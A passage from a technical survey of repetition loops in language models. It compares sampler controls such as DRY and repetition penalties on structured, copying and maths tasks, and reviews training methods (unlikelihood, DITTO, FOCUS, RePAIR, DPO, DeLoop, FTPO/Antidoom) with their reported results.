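Breaking a loop can help when the model still has useful content to produce. On Chen and Wang's structured prompts, DRY raised the average share of requested items delivered from 34.0% to 40.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 66.1% to 71.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Loops had caused some of the missing items, since a model stuck on item 30 never reaches item 31.

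By contrast, DRY made answers worse when there were few loops to break. Chen and Wang wrote 24 tasks whose answers followed entirely from rules in the prompt, such as sorting records or joining two tables. They scored the output with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong records. The default samplers produced only one loop in 720 attempts. Adding DRY lowered the F1 score from 31.3% to 18.6% on Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 24.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. It also raised the share of Qwen attempts that ended without an answer from 23.6% to 38.3%.

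### Damage to code and formatting

Code and structured data often allow only one correct token, so a penalty that changes the scores slightly can make the whole output unusable. Fiction is less sensitive because many words can replace a penalised one. The amount of damage depends on the penalty and on how often the model would have failed without it.

Chen and Wang tested several controls on the same 24 structured prompts, with 360 outputs per model and setting. Each cell below gives the result for Qwen3-4B first, then Llama-3.1-8B. The repetition, frequency and DRY penalties used a window of the previous 4,096 tokens, which covered the whole output.

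| Control added to the default sampler | Loops that ran to the length limit | Requested items produced | Valid JSON outputs, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 54 | 34.0% / 66.1% | 12 / 6 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 22 / 4 | 52.9% / 63.3% | 23 / 16 |
| Frequency penalty of 0.1 | 6 / 7 | 39.6% / 43.3% | 7 / 2 |
| DRY | 31 / 32 | 40.5% / 71.5% | 14 / 12 |
| DRY without sequence breakers | 0 / 0 | 42.7% / 60.7% | 8 / 5 |
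| Count term alone | 0 / 0 | 36.3% / 66.6% | 20 / 12 |

Replacing DRY's own penalty with the count term ended every loop before the limit without reducing the number of items on either model. DRY without breakers also ended the loops, but it produced valid JSON less often than ordinary DRY.

On Llama, the frequency penalty left only 7 loops that reached the limit, but the share of requested items that the model produced fell by more than a third. The penalty on a token grows each time it is repeated, so it also suppresses the punctuation and field names that every new item needs.

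The good result for a repetition penalty of 1.1 is compatible with Hollows's finding that a penalty of 1.3 corrupts JSON, because the tests differed in both penalty strength and the share of outputs that were valid without a penalty. In Hollows's test, that share was 97%, so a penalty could do little except harm. Here most outputs were invalid without one, so preventing loops could outweigh some damage to punctuation. With only 45 JSON outputs per cell, small differences between controls may be due to chance.

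Small changes in the strength of a repetition penalty can have large effects. On Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller Gemma 4 models, a penalty of 1.30 broke Rust code in 22 of 30 samples. Programs have to repeat variable names, brackets and semicolons, and the compiler does not accept substitutes. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code, though 30 samples could miss an occasional failure.

The penalty of 1.30 also garbled the wording of refusals. Refusals tend to reuse the same few phrases, so a repetition penalty can easily disrupt them. The garbled wording can leave the user unsure what the model has declined to do, though it doesn't mean that the model complied with the request. An operator who tests a penalty only on stories would miss both problems.

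Always giving the model a second token to choose from has a similar drawback. Roush and colleagues modified a sampler to keep at least the two most probable tokens at every step, so that the model could leave a loop. At temperature 2, this reduced terminal loops in fiction from 75% to 2% with almost no change in quality. But when a coding agent issues a command to a computer, the second token can be a typing error, and the agents' average number of malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per task.

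At the NAACL conference in 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed RAP (repetition-aware performance), a metric that combines a model's score on a task with a measure of how much its output repeats. An operator can try several values of the repetition penalty and choose the one with the best combined score. The choice depends on how heavily the metric counts repetition, and a fiction service and a coding assistant would probably want different weights.

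Computing time is a smaller concern. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY added 2.6% to the time per token on a 3-billion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens of context. The largest slowdown in their main tests was 6.4%, on the smallest model.

### When the user asks for repetition

Chen and Wang wrote twelve prompts that can't be fulfilled without copying text, including prompts to copy a sentence five or eight times, to repeat a chorus after each of four verses, and to put the same line in every SQL statement. They counted an output as a success if it contained the text the required number of times, ignoring differences in spacing.

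With DRY on, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 95% to 10% and Qwen3-4B's from 91% to 12%. Neither model ever succeeded in copying a paragraph three times with DRY on, although both always did without it.

Choruses were a partial exception. Qwen's success rate on them fell only from 80% to 75% with DRY. The lines were short and ended in line breaks, which are sequence breakers, so the penalty stayed small. This did not help Llama, whose success rate on choruses fell from 70% to zero.

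Ten more tasks required a fixed note of more than 25 tokens in every record of a dataset. With the default samplers, Qwen had an average F1 score of 37.8% and Llama 24.8%. With DRY, both models scored zero on every task. They often inserted extra spaces into later copies of the note, which broke the exact match and avoided the penalty. The altered note would look almost correct to a reader, but a program that compares the records character by character would treat it as a different note.

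Weidmann and colleagues also included prompts for exact copying and necessary repetition, and they present DRY's effect on them favourably. But their measure counts every copied sequence, including the ones the user requested. When the user asks for an exact quotation, a lower copying rate could mean that the model stopped before adding an unwanted second copy, or that it misquoted the first. Checking the quotation would show which. Chen and Wang do check the requested text, and their results are much less favourable.

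Using the count term in place of DRY recovered part of the loss. In a stricter test with 16 tasks and 160 attempts per model, the default samplers succeeded 126 times on Qwen and 120 times on Llama. Successes fell to 29 and 17 with DRY, and to 76 and 62 with the count term alone. The count term still can't distinguish a requested tenth copy from an unwanted one, because nothing in the text indicates which it is. The operator's safest option is therefore to turn the penalty off for requests that depend on copying.

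### The disagreement over mathematics

Mathematical working also reuses exact expressions, often many times. The evidence on whether DRY interferes with it is mixed. Weidmann and colleagues found no meaningful loss on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and concluded that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general-purpose chat. Chen and Wang found losses on GSM8K and much larger ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems.

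| Study and model | Test | Correct without DRY | Correct with DRY | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidmann and colleagues, Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 92.1% | 92.0% | −0.1 |
| Chen and Wang, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −2.5 |
| Chen and Wang, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −5.1 |
| Chen and Wang, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | −14.2 |
| Chen and Wang, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −11.4 |

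GSM8K is the only benchmark both groups used, and their results on it conflict. One group found a loss of 0.1 points on one model, while the other found losses of 2.5 and 5.1 points on two other models. The earlier study did not test MATH-500, where the later one found large losses. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or on MT-Bench, which scores conversations. Neither depends as heavily as the math benchmarks on copying long expressions correctly.

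The losses on the smaller models are well supported. Chen and Wang used the same problems and random seeds with and without DRY. For the largest loss, 14.2 points, the 95% confidence interval ran from 10.4 to 18.0. When they replaced DRY's length-based penalty with the count term, accuracy returned to within one point of the default on all four combinations of model and test, so penalising long matches very likely caused the loss.

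The errors fit this explanation. On one problem, Qwen correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ but gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its final answer. Copying the correct expression would have incurred a penalty. More often, Qwen reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, as it did on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems that it lost under DRY. Most of the problems that Llama lost ended in a wrong answer.

Length could explain part of the disagreement, because a longer solution contains more earlier text for the next expression to match. Weidmann and colleagues used a 256-token limit in their main experiments and gave no separate limit for GSM8K, where a solution may need only a few lines of arithmetic. Length would also account for the larger losses on MATH-500, where harder problems need longer derivations.

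The look-back window accounts for some of the gap. Weidmann and colleagues let DRY look back 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096. When Chen and Wang repeated MATH-500 with the shorter window, Qwen's accuracy rose by 5.0 points, about a third of the loss, but remained 9.2 points below the default. Llama's rose by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

Model size is another possible cause. The 70-billion-parameter model has about nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, and it may be better at finding a correct alternative when DRY penalises the obvious next token. It may also favour the correct token strongly enough to overcome a small penalty. Neither advantage would help much with a long exact match, because DRY's penalty soon becomes enormous.

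The result on the large model is also slightly surprising because the other controls lowered GSM8K accuracy in the same test, a repetition penalty by 3.7 points and blocking repeated 4-token sequences by 10.9 points. DRY is gentler than blocking on short matches but has almost the same effect on long ones. It could have avoided a loss if the solutions rarely needed long exact copies, in which case the length of the solutions would again matter.

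Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Weidmann and colleagues used all 1,319 GSM8K problems, as Chen and Wang did, their measured change of 0.1 points would have a margin of error of about two points, assuming the two runs were independent. They could therefore have missed a small loss on the large model, but probably not a loss of five points. Both groups also had a stake in the result, since one developed DRY and the other proposed a replacement for part of it.

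Running Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on both GSM8K and MATH-500 would show whether model size or problem length better explains the results. Both models would use the same sampler, random seeds and 8,192-token limit, and each would be tested with DRY off, with a 1,024-token DRY window and with a 4,096-token one. If the large model kept its accuracy on MATH-500 while the small one lost ten points, model size would be the better explanation. If both lost accuracy on the long solutions, the GSM8K result would mainly reflect how short its problems are. Without that comparison, operators have good reason to turn DRY off for mathematics on small models, but little evidence either way about long derivations on large ones.

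## Training models not to loop

Training can make a model less likely to repeat a phrase, even before the sampler adjusts the probabilities. Ordinary training doesn't do this reliably, and training models to reason at length has made looping worse.

### Why trained models still loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They used no repetition penalty and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures. In one family of Qwen models, the share of greedy responses that looped fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion.

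Many small reasoning models are made by distillation, which trains a "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". QwQ-32B, the teacher of the OpenThinker3 models, looped in 4% of its greedy responses. Its 7-billion-parameter student looped in 10% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student in 30%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. Size alone can't explain the rates, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model looped about nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which is the same size. The smallest OpenThinker3 model also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

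The researchers trained small networks from scratch on an artificial puzzle to find out how a learning error turns into a loop. The puzzle is a map in which a start point leads to a hub, and five separate paths run outwards from it. The network receives the map and a destination at the end of one path, and has to write out a route. The training examples were walks that sometimes moved forward and sometimes jumped back, to imitate reasoning that backtracks.

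### A hard step beside an easy one

In one version of the puzzle, each step of the training walks had a 70% chance of moving towards the destination and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. Every move is easy to learn except the one at the hub, where the network has to learn which of the five paths is right. If it can't, the standard training objective leads it to split the 70% equally, giving each path 14%. Jumping back, still at 30%, is then the most probable move. Greedy decoding therefore jumps back to the start, walks to the hub again and repeats the loop, because the probabilities there haven't changed.

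In general, suppose the training text takes an easy backward step with probability $p$, and the model can't distinguish the correct forward step from the others in a set of $n$. Greedy decoding chooses the backward step whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p$ at 0.3, three indistinguishable options are enough. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. In a proof, restating a known fact might be the easy backward step, while the next real step is hard to distinguish from several plausible wrong ones.

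The trained networks behaved much as the formula predicts. They solved 5.5% of the puzzles under greedy decoding, although picking a path at random would have solved 20%. The looping almost disappeared on a map with shorter paths, where the choice at the hub is easier to learn.

Something similar happened in a real trace, where OpenThinker3-1.5B was working on a problem about grouping twelve letters into two-letter words and kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off where the final loop began and had both student and teacher continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight.

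### Small errors that persist

Loops also appeared when nothing in the puzzle was hard to learn. In another version, each training walk followed one of the five paths at random, returned to the start if the endpoint was wrong, and repeated the process. The network gave each path close to the correct probability of 20%. But its small errors changed little from one visit to the next, and its most probable move was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub.

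Greedy decoding always picks the most probable move, even when its lead is tiny. With greedy decoding, the network took its most-visited path almost 12 times per puzzle on average and solved only 44% of the puzzles. Its second most probable move was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes that move, so the network wasn't just copying its last choice.

These loops disappeared when the walks in the training data were made slightly less likely to take a path they had already tried. The greedy network then solved every puzzle without repeating a path. The researchers suggest that developers could likewise choose teacher texts in which a failure is followed by a new approach.

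The two versions of the puzzle also explain why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Where the errors were small, any positive temperature they tested raised accuracy to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the answers were as short as the teacher's. Where the choice at the hub was hard, they added wrong turns to the training walks to teach the network to explore. At a temperature of 1 it then solved 72% of the puzzles, but its answers averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Randomness helped it escape the loop but did not make the right path more probable. The OpenThinker3 students likewise looped little at high temperatures but gave much longer responses than their teacher.

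These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained the puzzle networks after a reader found a programming error, which did not affect the tests on real models. It is still unknown how much of the looping in real models comes from each mechanism, because nobody can list every possible next step in a real chain of reasoning and measure its probability.

### Repetition in the training text

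*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li et al., 2023) linked a model's repetition to repetition in its training text. Pipis and colleagues describe this as a key insight of its time, and note that looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved their fine-tuning examples. Reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking and restatement, reversed this trend. In the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families, the reasoning versions looped heavily while the ordinary chat versions barely looped.

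The puzzle results give some support for the link. The researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that only went round in circles. The network's early moves hardly changed, but once it had started looping, the probability of another round climbed towards 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. Very little repetitive text can therefore produce the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in sentences. A developer would struggle to filter the last 0.1% out of trillions of tokens.

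### Penalising repetition in the loss

Standard training raises the probability of whatever token comes next in the training text. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck and colleagues added a term that lowers the probability of tokens the text has already used. In the token-level version, the loss at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

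where $x_t$ is the correct next token and $C_t$ contains every earlier token except $x_t$. With α at 0.5, the loss for giving a used token a probability of 10% is 0.05. At 50% it is 0.35, and at 99% it is 2.3, so the pressure is greatest where the model is almost certain to repeat a token wrongly.

The correct token is exempt, so the model can still learn to write "the" where a human writer did. This makes the method more selective than a repetition penalty applied at generation time. But the added term provides no signal about what to write instead. Human text also rarely loops, so training on it rarely includes contexts where a loop has already started.

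Xu and colleagues dealt with the second problem by manufacturing loops. Their 2022 method, DITTO, repeats a sentence many times and trains the model to make each copy less probable than the one before. For token $l$ of copy $n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\Bigl(1 - \bigl|\,p(x_{n,l}) - \lambda\, p^*(x_{n-1,l})\,\bigr|\Bigr)$$

where $p^*$ is the probability of the same token in the previous copy, held fixed as a target. With λ at 0.5, a token that had a probability of 80% in one copy should have 40% in the next and 20% in the one after. The loss is zero when the model hits the target. DITTO acts directly on the self-reinforcement, but it too leaves open what should follow, and the manufactured loops take up training time. In the standard setting they make up half the training data.

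### Repairing pruned models

A later comparison tested both methods on pruned models. Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster, and developers then fine-tune the rest to recover lost knowledge. In tests by Lee and colleagues, repetition dominated 26.6% of greedy outputs before pruning and about 63% afterwards, even with fine-tuning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) also reports loops in pruned reasoning models, and blocks them during generation by banning any repeat of a 32-token sequence.

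Lee and colleagues tested how much repetition depends on entering a loop rather than staying in it. They took looping outputs from the unpruned model, replaced the first two tokens of each loop with likely alternatives, and let the model generate the rest as usual. Repetition fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling. Most of these loops therefore depended on the choice of one or two tokens near the start. A sampler can't make this correction during generation, because a loop can't be detected until the text repeats.

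They designed two training methods to use this information. FOCUS changes distillation, in which the pruned model learns to reproduce the probabilities of the unpruned one. A pruned network can't match them all, and tends to leak probability to tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely, some of which lead into loops. FOCUS therefore weights each token by

$$w = q^{\beta} + (1-q)^{\gamma}$$

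where $q$ is the teacher's probability for it. With both exponents at 15, a token at 99% or at 1% has a weight of 0.86, while a token at 50% has a weight below 0.0001. The pruned model's limited capacity goes to matching the teacher where the teacher is sure that a token is right or wrong.

RePAIR uses pairs of continuations. Whenever the pruned model loops, the researchers keep the looping text as the bad example. They then go back to just before the loop began and have the unpruned model continue from there, which gives the good example. With $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for the average negative log-probability per token of the good and the bad continuation, the loss is

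$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; m + \ell^+ - \ell^-\right)$$

The loss is zero once the good continuation is more probable than the bad one by the margin $m$. Unlike unlikelihood training and DITTO, RePAIR shows the model what to write instead of the loop. The researchers collected 12,000 pairs and found that training on about 4,000 worked nearly as well.

The table shows the share of outputs, sampled with top-p at 0.9, in which repeated sequences covered at least 30% of the text. The first two models continued Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens, and the third answered instructions.

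| Training after pruning | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.30% | 1.13% | 1.97% |
| With unlikelihood training | 5.37% | 1.50% | 3.10% |
| With DITTO | 5.27% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| With RePAIR | 2.23% | 0.50% | 0.63% |
| FOCUS | 1.73% | 0.13% | 0.73% |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.57% | 0.00% | 0.23% |

The older methods helped on the first model but not consistently on the other two. Unlikelihood training left more repetition than ordinary distillation on both of those, and DITTO left less on only one. These older methods may do better on unpruned models or with other settings. FOCUS and RePAIR reduced repetition on all three models.

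Combining the two methods did little harm by the paper's measures. It barely changed accuracy on six sets of questions, but on Llama-3.1-8B it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 21.7 to 23.1. The gain in quality was also small. When another language model compared outputs from ordinary distillation and FOCUS, each won 40.1% of the time. FOCUS with RePAIR beat FOCUS alone by 41.4% to 36.0%. As with DRY in the novel-writing test, removing loops did little to improve the rest of the text. An output of 100 tokens is also too short to show loops that start thousands of tokens in, as they may in reasoning models.

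### Looping answers as rejected examples

Developers can turn preference training against loops by using looping answers as the rejected examples. The most common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy from before the training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For an answer $y$ to a given prompt, let

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

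which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less so. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\bigr)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens.

The length of loops causes a problem for this formula. Suppose the chosen answer has 500 tokens and the rejected loop has 10,000. Lowering the log-probability of each token in the loop by 0.01 lowers the loop's total by 100, so the loop would dominate the comparison. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from the small-model developer Liquid AI, describes a variant that divides each $r(y)$ by the length of the answer, so that short and long answers count equally.

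Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a post from January 2026, gives the most detailed account of using this kind of training against loops. It covers a 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model small enough to run on a phone. For each prompt, the developers had the model write five answers with random sampling and one with greedy decoding, and a second language model scored all six. The best-scoring answer became the chosen example. The rejected example was a looping answer if there was one, whatever its score, and otherwise the worst-scoring answer.

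That exception is useful because a loop can contain a correct answer. Pipis and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models often solved a problem and then repeatedly wrote that they would now present the answer. A judge might give such a response a high score. In *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (2026), Maxime Labonne, who leads pre-training at Liquid AI, gives a slightly different account of the procedure, in which the rejected answer is simply the one with the lowest score. That method works against loops only if the judge reliably marks them down.

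### Rewards that count against repetition

After preference training, Liquid AI used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution, and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer that loops until it reaches the length limit never includes a final result, so it gets no reward for correctness. Early in this stage, Liquid AI also lowered the reward for answers that repeated sequences of tokens.

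The repetition penalty helps most when a reward for correctness gives no training signal. Liquid AI's method compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. Suppose the model writes four answers to a very hard problem, all wrong, and one of them loops. If only correctness is rewarded, all four score 0 and the comparison can't separate them. With a repetition penalty of 0.5 (an invented value), the looping answer scores −0.5 and the average is −0.125. Training then makes the looping answer less probable and the other three slightly more probable. Pipis and colleagues found most of the looping on hard problems.

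Liquid AI reports the following loop rates for its model.

| After this stage | Share of responses with a doom loop |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which already includes reasoning examples | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of good reasoning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning on good examples barely changed the looping rate, although according to Labonne none of the examples looped. This is plausible, since a model trained only on good text gets no direct signal about its own loops. For the same reason, Labonne suspects that a small model can't learn good behaviour just by distillation from a larger one, and the results for the OpenThinker3 students support this.

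The figures come from the developer, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them. Liquid AI calls the test prompts representative, while the written account of Labonne's talk describes them as difficult tasks from several benchmarks. Neither source gives the rule for detecting a loop or the length limit. The final model also merges many separately trained versions, so the drop in the last row can't be credited to the repetition penalty alone. In Microsoft's case, looping barely changed after a light round of reinforcement learning, going from 43% to 45% of greedy responses. This suggests that correctness rewards alone may do little to reduce looping, at least in small amounts.

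Training of this kind might also teach a model to repeat the same ideas in different words. A penalty on repeated sequences doesn't apply when a model re-derives the same fact in a new sentence each time, as it did at the start of some traces in Pipis and colleagues' study. The correctness reward discourages this, because the model still has to reach an answer within the limit. A test for this kind of looping would have to count repeated ideas as well as repeated strings.

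Liquid AI also still recommends a penalty at generation time. Its Hugging Face page for the model, *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, recommends a repetition penalty of 1.05 with a temperature of 0.05.

### Agents that repeat an action

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a command line. It can loop without repeating much text by making the same call again and getting the same result. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied preference training to these loops and compared it with several alternatives on the same model.

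The main test used Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls. With its full history available, the agent repeated at least one call in 29.0% of tasks. When the software summarised older steps to save space, as it often has to in long tasks, the figure rose to 57.3%. Forgetting explains only part of the repetition, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

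DeLoop takes its training pairs from the agent's own runs. The repeated call is the rejected example, and the first later action that breaks out of the loop is the chosen one. This method needs no judge or correct solutions, and it can use runs that failed. DPO on 8,000 such pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's looping rate to 6.1% of tasks, compared with 42.7% for fine-tuning on successful runs and 15.0% for reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeated call. Because this comparison is controlled, it is better evidence than Liquid AI's sequence of stages that preference training reduces looping more than fine-tuning on good examples does.

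The researchers also tried an external filter that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. With the filter on, the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without it. DeLoop lowered that share to 13.6%.

Reducing loops didn't always raise task success by much. Qwen3-8B's success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, while its average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7. Shorter runs leave fewer chances to repeat a call, which probably accounts for some of the drop in looping. The larger Qwen3-32B gained more, with its loop rate falling from 38.5% to 12.9% and its success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%. A model that can solve the task seems to make better use of the steps it saves.

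### When further training causes loops

Some training creates loops. *RAGEN* (2025), which Chen and colleagues cite, shows that reinforcement learning over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning.

Too much anti-loop training can also cause loops. Liquid AI developed an anti-loop method that trains on single tokens. The company reports that stopping early typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, but that training for longer tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. It gives no loop rates for the degraded models. *Jais 3* (2026) uses the method between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a family of Arabic-centred models.

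These reports, together with the contrast between chat and reasoning versions of the same model, are reasonable evidence that post-training can cause repetition as well as cure it. A business that fine-tunes an open model on its own data can't assume the developer's loop rate still applies, and needs to measure the rate again on its own prompts.

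## Repairing a model at the point where loops begin

Lee and colleagues found that one or two tokens can determine whether an answer loops, though the answer may run to thousands of tokens. A developer can find those tokens after a loop occurs and change the model so that it continues differently next time, either by training on only those tokens or by editing a few of the model's internal components without training.

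### Training on a single token

The training method comes from work on a different kind of repetition, the overuse of certain words across many separate texts. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found that the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma-3-12B as in human writing. A repetition penalty doesn't help here, because the first use of the name in each story doesn't repeat anything earlier in that story.

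Banning tokens is too crude because it also blocks unrelated words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "cat" blocks every other word that starts with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, token banning lowered a writing score, assigned by a language model, from 68 to 28 out of 100. A sampler built for the same study waits until a banned phrase is complete, then backs up and chooses another opening. It removed every banned phrase without lowering the score, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

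Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) uses the sampler's corrections as training data. Each example contains the text up to a banned phrase, the rejected token that begins the phrase, and several chosen alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen tokens include "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The example ends there, so it doesn't train the model on the rest of the story.

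Write $\Delta_c$ for the logit of chosen token $c$ minus the logit of the rejected token. The main part of the loss pushes each chosen token ahead by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

The default margin is 2. Suppose that "Nadia" trails "Elara" by 2, "Freya" leads it by 1 and "Isolde" leads it by 3. "Nadia" then has a weight of 1 and a penalty of 4.02, "Freya" has a weight of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.31, and "Isolde" has a weight of 0. The loss is the weighted average of the penalties, 3.12. Once every chosen token leads by at least 2, this part of the loss is zero.

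Two further terms keep the model close to its original logits, $y^{\text{ref}}$. With $T$ for the set of chosen and rejected tokens, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{j \in T}{\text{mean}}\, \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - 0.5,\ 0\right)^2 + \lambda_2\, \underset{j \notin T}{\text{mean}}\, \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

In the published settings, $\lambda_1$ is 0.05 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.4. The chosen and rejected tokens can move by up to half a logit without penalty and by more with a small penalty, while the rest of the vocabulary is constrained much more tightly.

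The comparison uses logits because probabilities have to add up to 100%. If "Elara" falls from 90% to 10%, the other names become more probable even if their logits stay the same. A term that penalized changes in probability would treat this increase as drift and adjust tokens that have nothing to do with the problem.

### What the safeguards prevent

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on the same single-token examples with FTPO and with DPO, the usual method of preference training. Another language model scored stories of about 30,000 tokens, and their length makes this long-form score sensitive to repetition.

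| Training | Banned phrases removed | Long-form score | Variety of vocabulary | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

DPO has no cut-off, so the gap between chosen and rejected tokens keeps growing as training continues. A stricter DPO setting kept quality within 1% of the original but removed only 75% of the banned phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO in the same test. DPO had only one token per example to learn from here, so these results don't count against using it on whole answers, as Liquid AI did to reduce looping.

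The cut-off was essential to FTPO too. When the researchers raised the margin from 2 to 16, which in effect removes the cut-off, training eliminated 98% of the banned phrases but reduced the output to single words repeated over and over. The writing score fell from 68 to 20. Removing the term that holds the chosen and rejected tokens near their original logits lowered the score to 40. Llama-3.3-70B was more fragile than the other models. To avoid repetition in its long stories, the researchers had to limit training to the final output layer, which eliminated only 66% of the banned phrases.

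### Finding the token that starts a loop

Samuel Paech later adapted FTPO at Liquid AI to reduce looping. Liquid AI's July 2026 post, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, describes the result, Antidoom. Liquid AI uses "doom loop" for any span that a model repeats until it reaches its length limit, so its figures mostly concern verbatim repetition.

The developer runs the model at a low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. A program then looks for a section that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters, goes back to the first repeat, and marks its first token as rejected. The chosen tokens are up to 20 of the model's most probable alternatives at that position, after a filter removes very short ones and stray symbols. In the harbour loop, the rejected token would be the "The" that opens the second copy, and the chosen tokens might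 include "Ferries" and "Officials".

This procedure needs no larger model, no judge and no correct solutions, but it does not check whether a chosen token leads to a good answer. RePAIR, the method for pruned models, at least supplies a full continuation from a better model.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" began 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. Banning these words would therefore miss most loops, and it would also do harm because "Wait" and "Alternatively" often introduce a useful check or a new approach. Before training, Liquid AI reduces how often the most common rejected tokens appear in the data, because suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse.

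The share of responses with a loop fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for that early version on hard mathematics and coding prompts. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Collecting 20,000 examples from the Liquid model took about an hour on eight graphics processors, and training took one to two hours on a single processor. A second round can help because the new continuations sometimes lead into loops that did not appear in the first.

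Benchmark scores rose as well. Liquid AI attributes the whole gain to reduced looping, arguing that the training examples teach nothing about mathematics or code. The effect of temperature fits this explanation. Before training, scores rose with temperature as loops became rarer, but after training they were highest near greedy decoding and fell as the temperature approached 1. The common advice to run reasoning models at a higher temperature may therefore work more by reducing loops than by helping models explore different solutions, at least for these two models.

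### Antidoom outside Liquid AI

Liquid AI tested its own method, so outside results are stronger evidence. Hugging Face user jiguack used the method to train the larger Qwen3.5-9B, published as *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, and tested it on 153 MATH-500 problems that weren't used to make training examples, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer.

| Control | Answers with a loop | Correct answers |
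|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.10 | 12.4% | 63.4% |
| Antidoom training | 19.6–26.8%, depending on the version | 67–68% |
| Antidoom training and the penalty | 7.2% | 69.9% |

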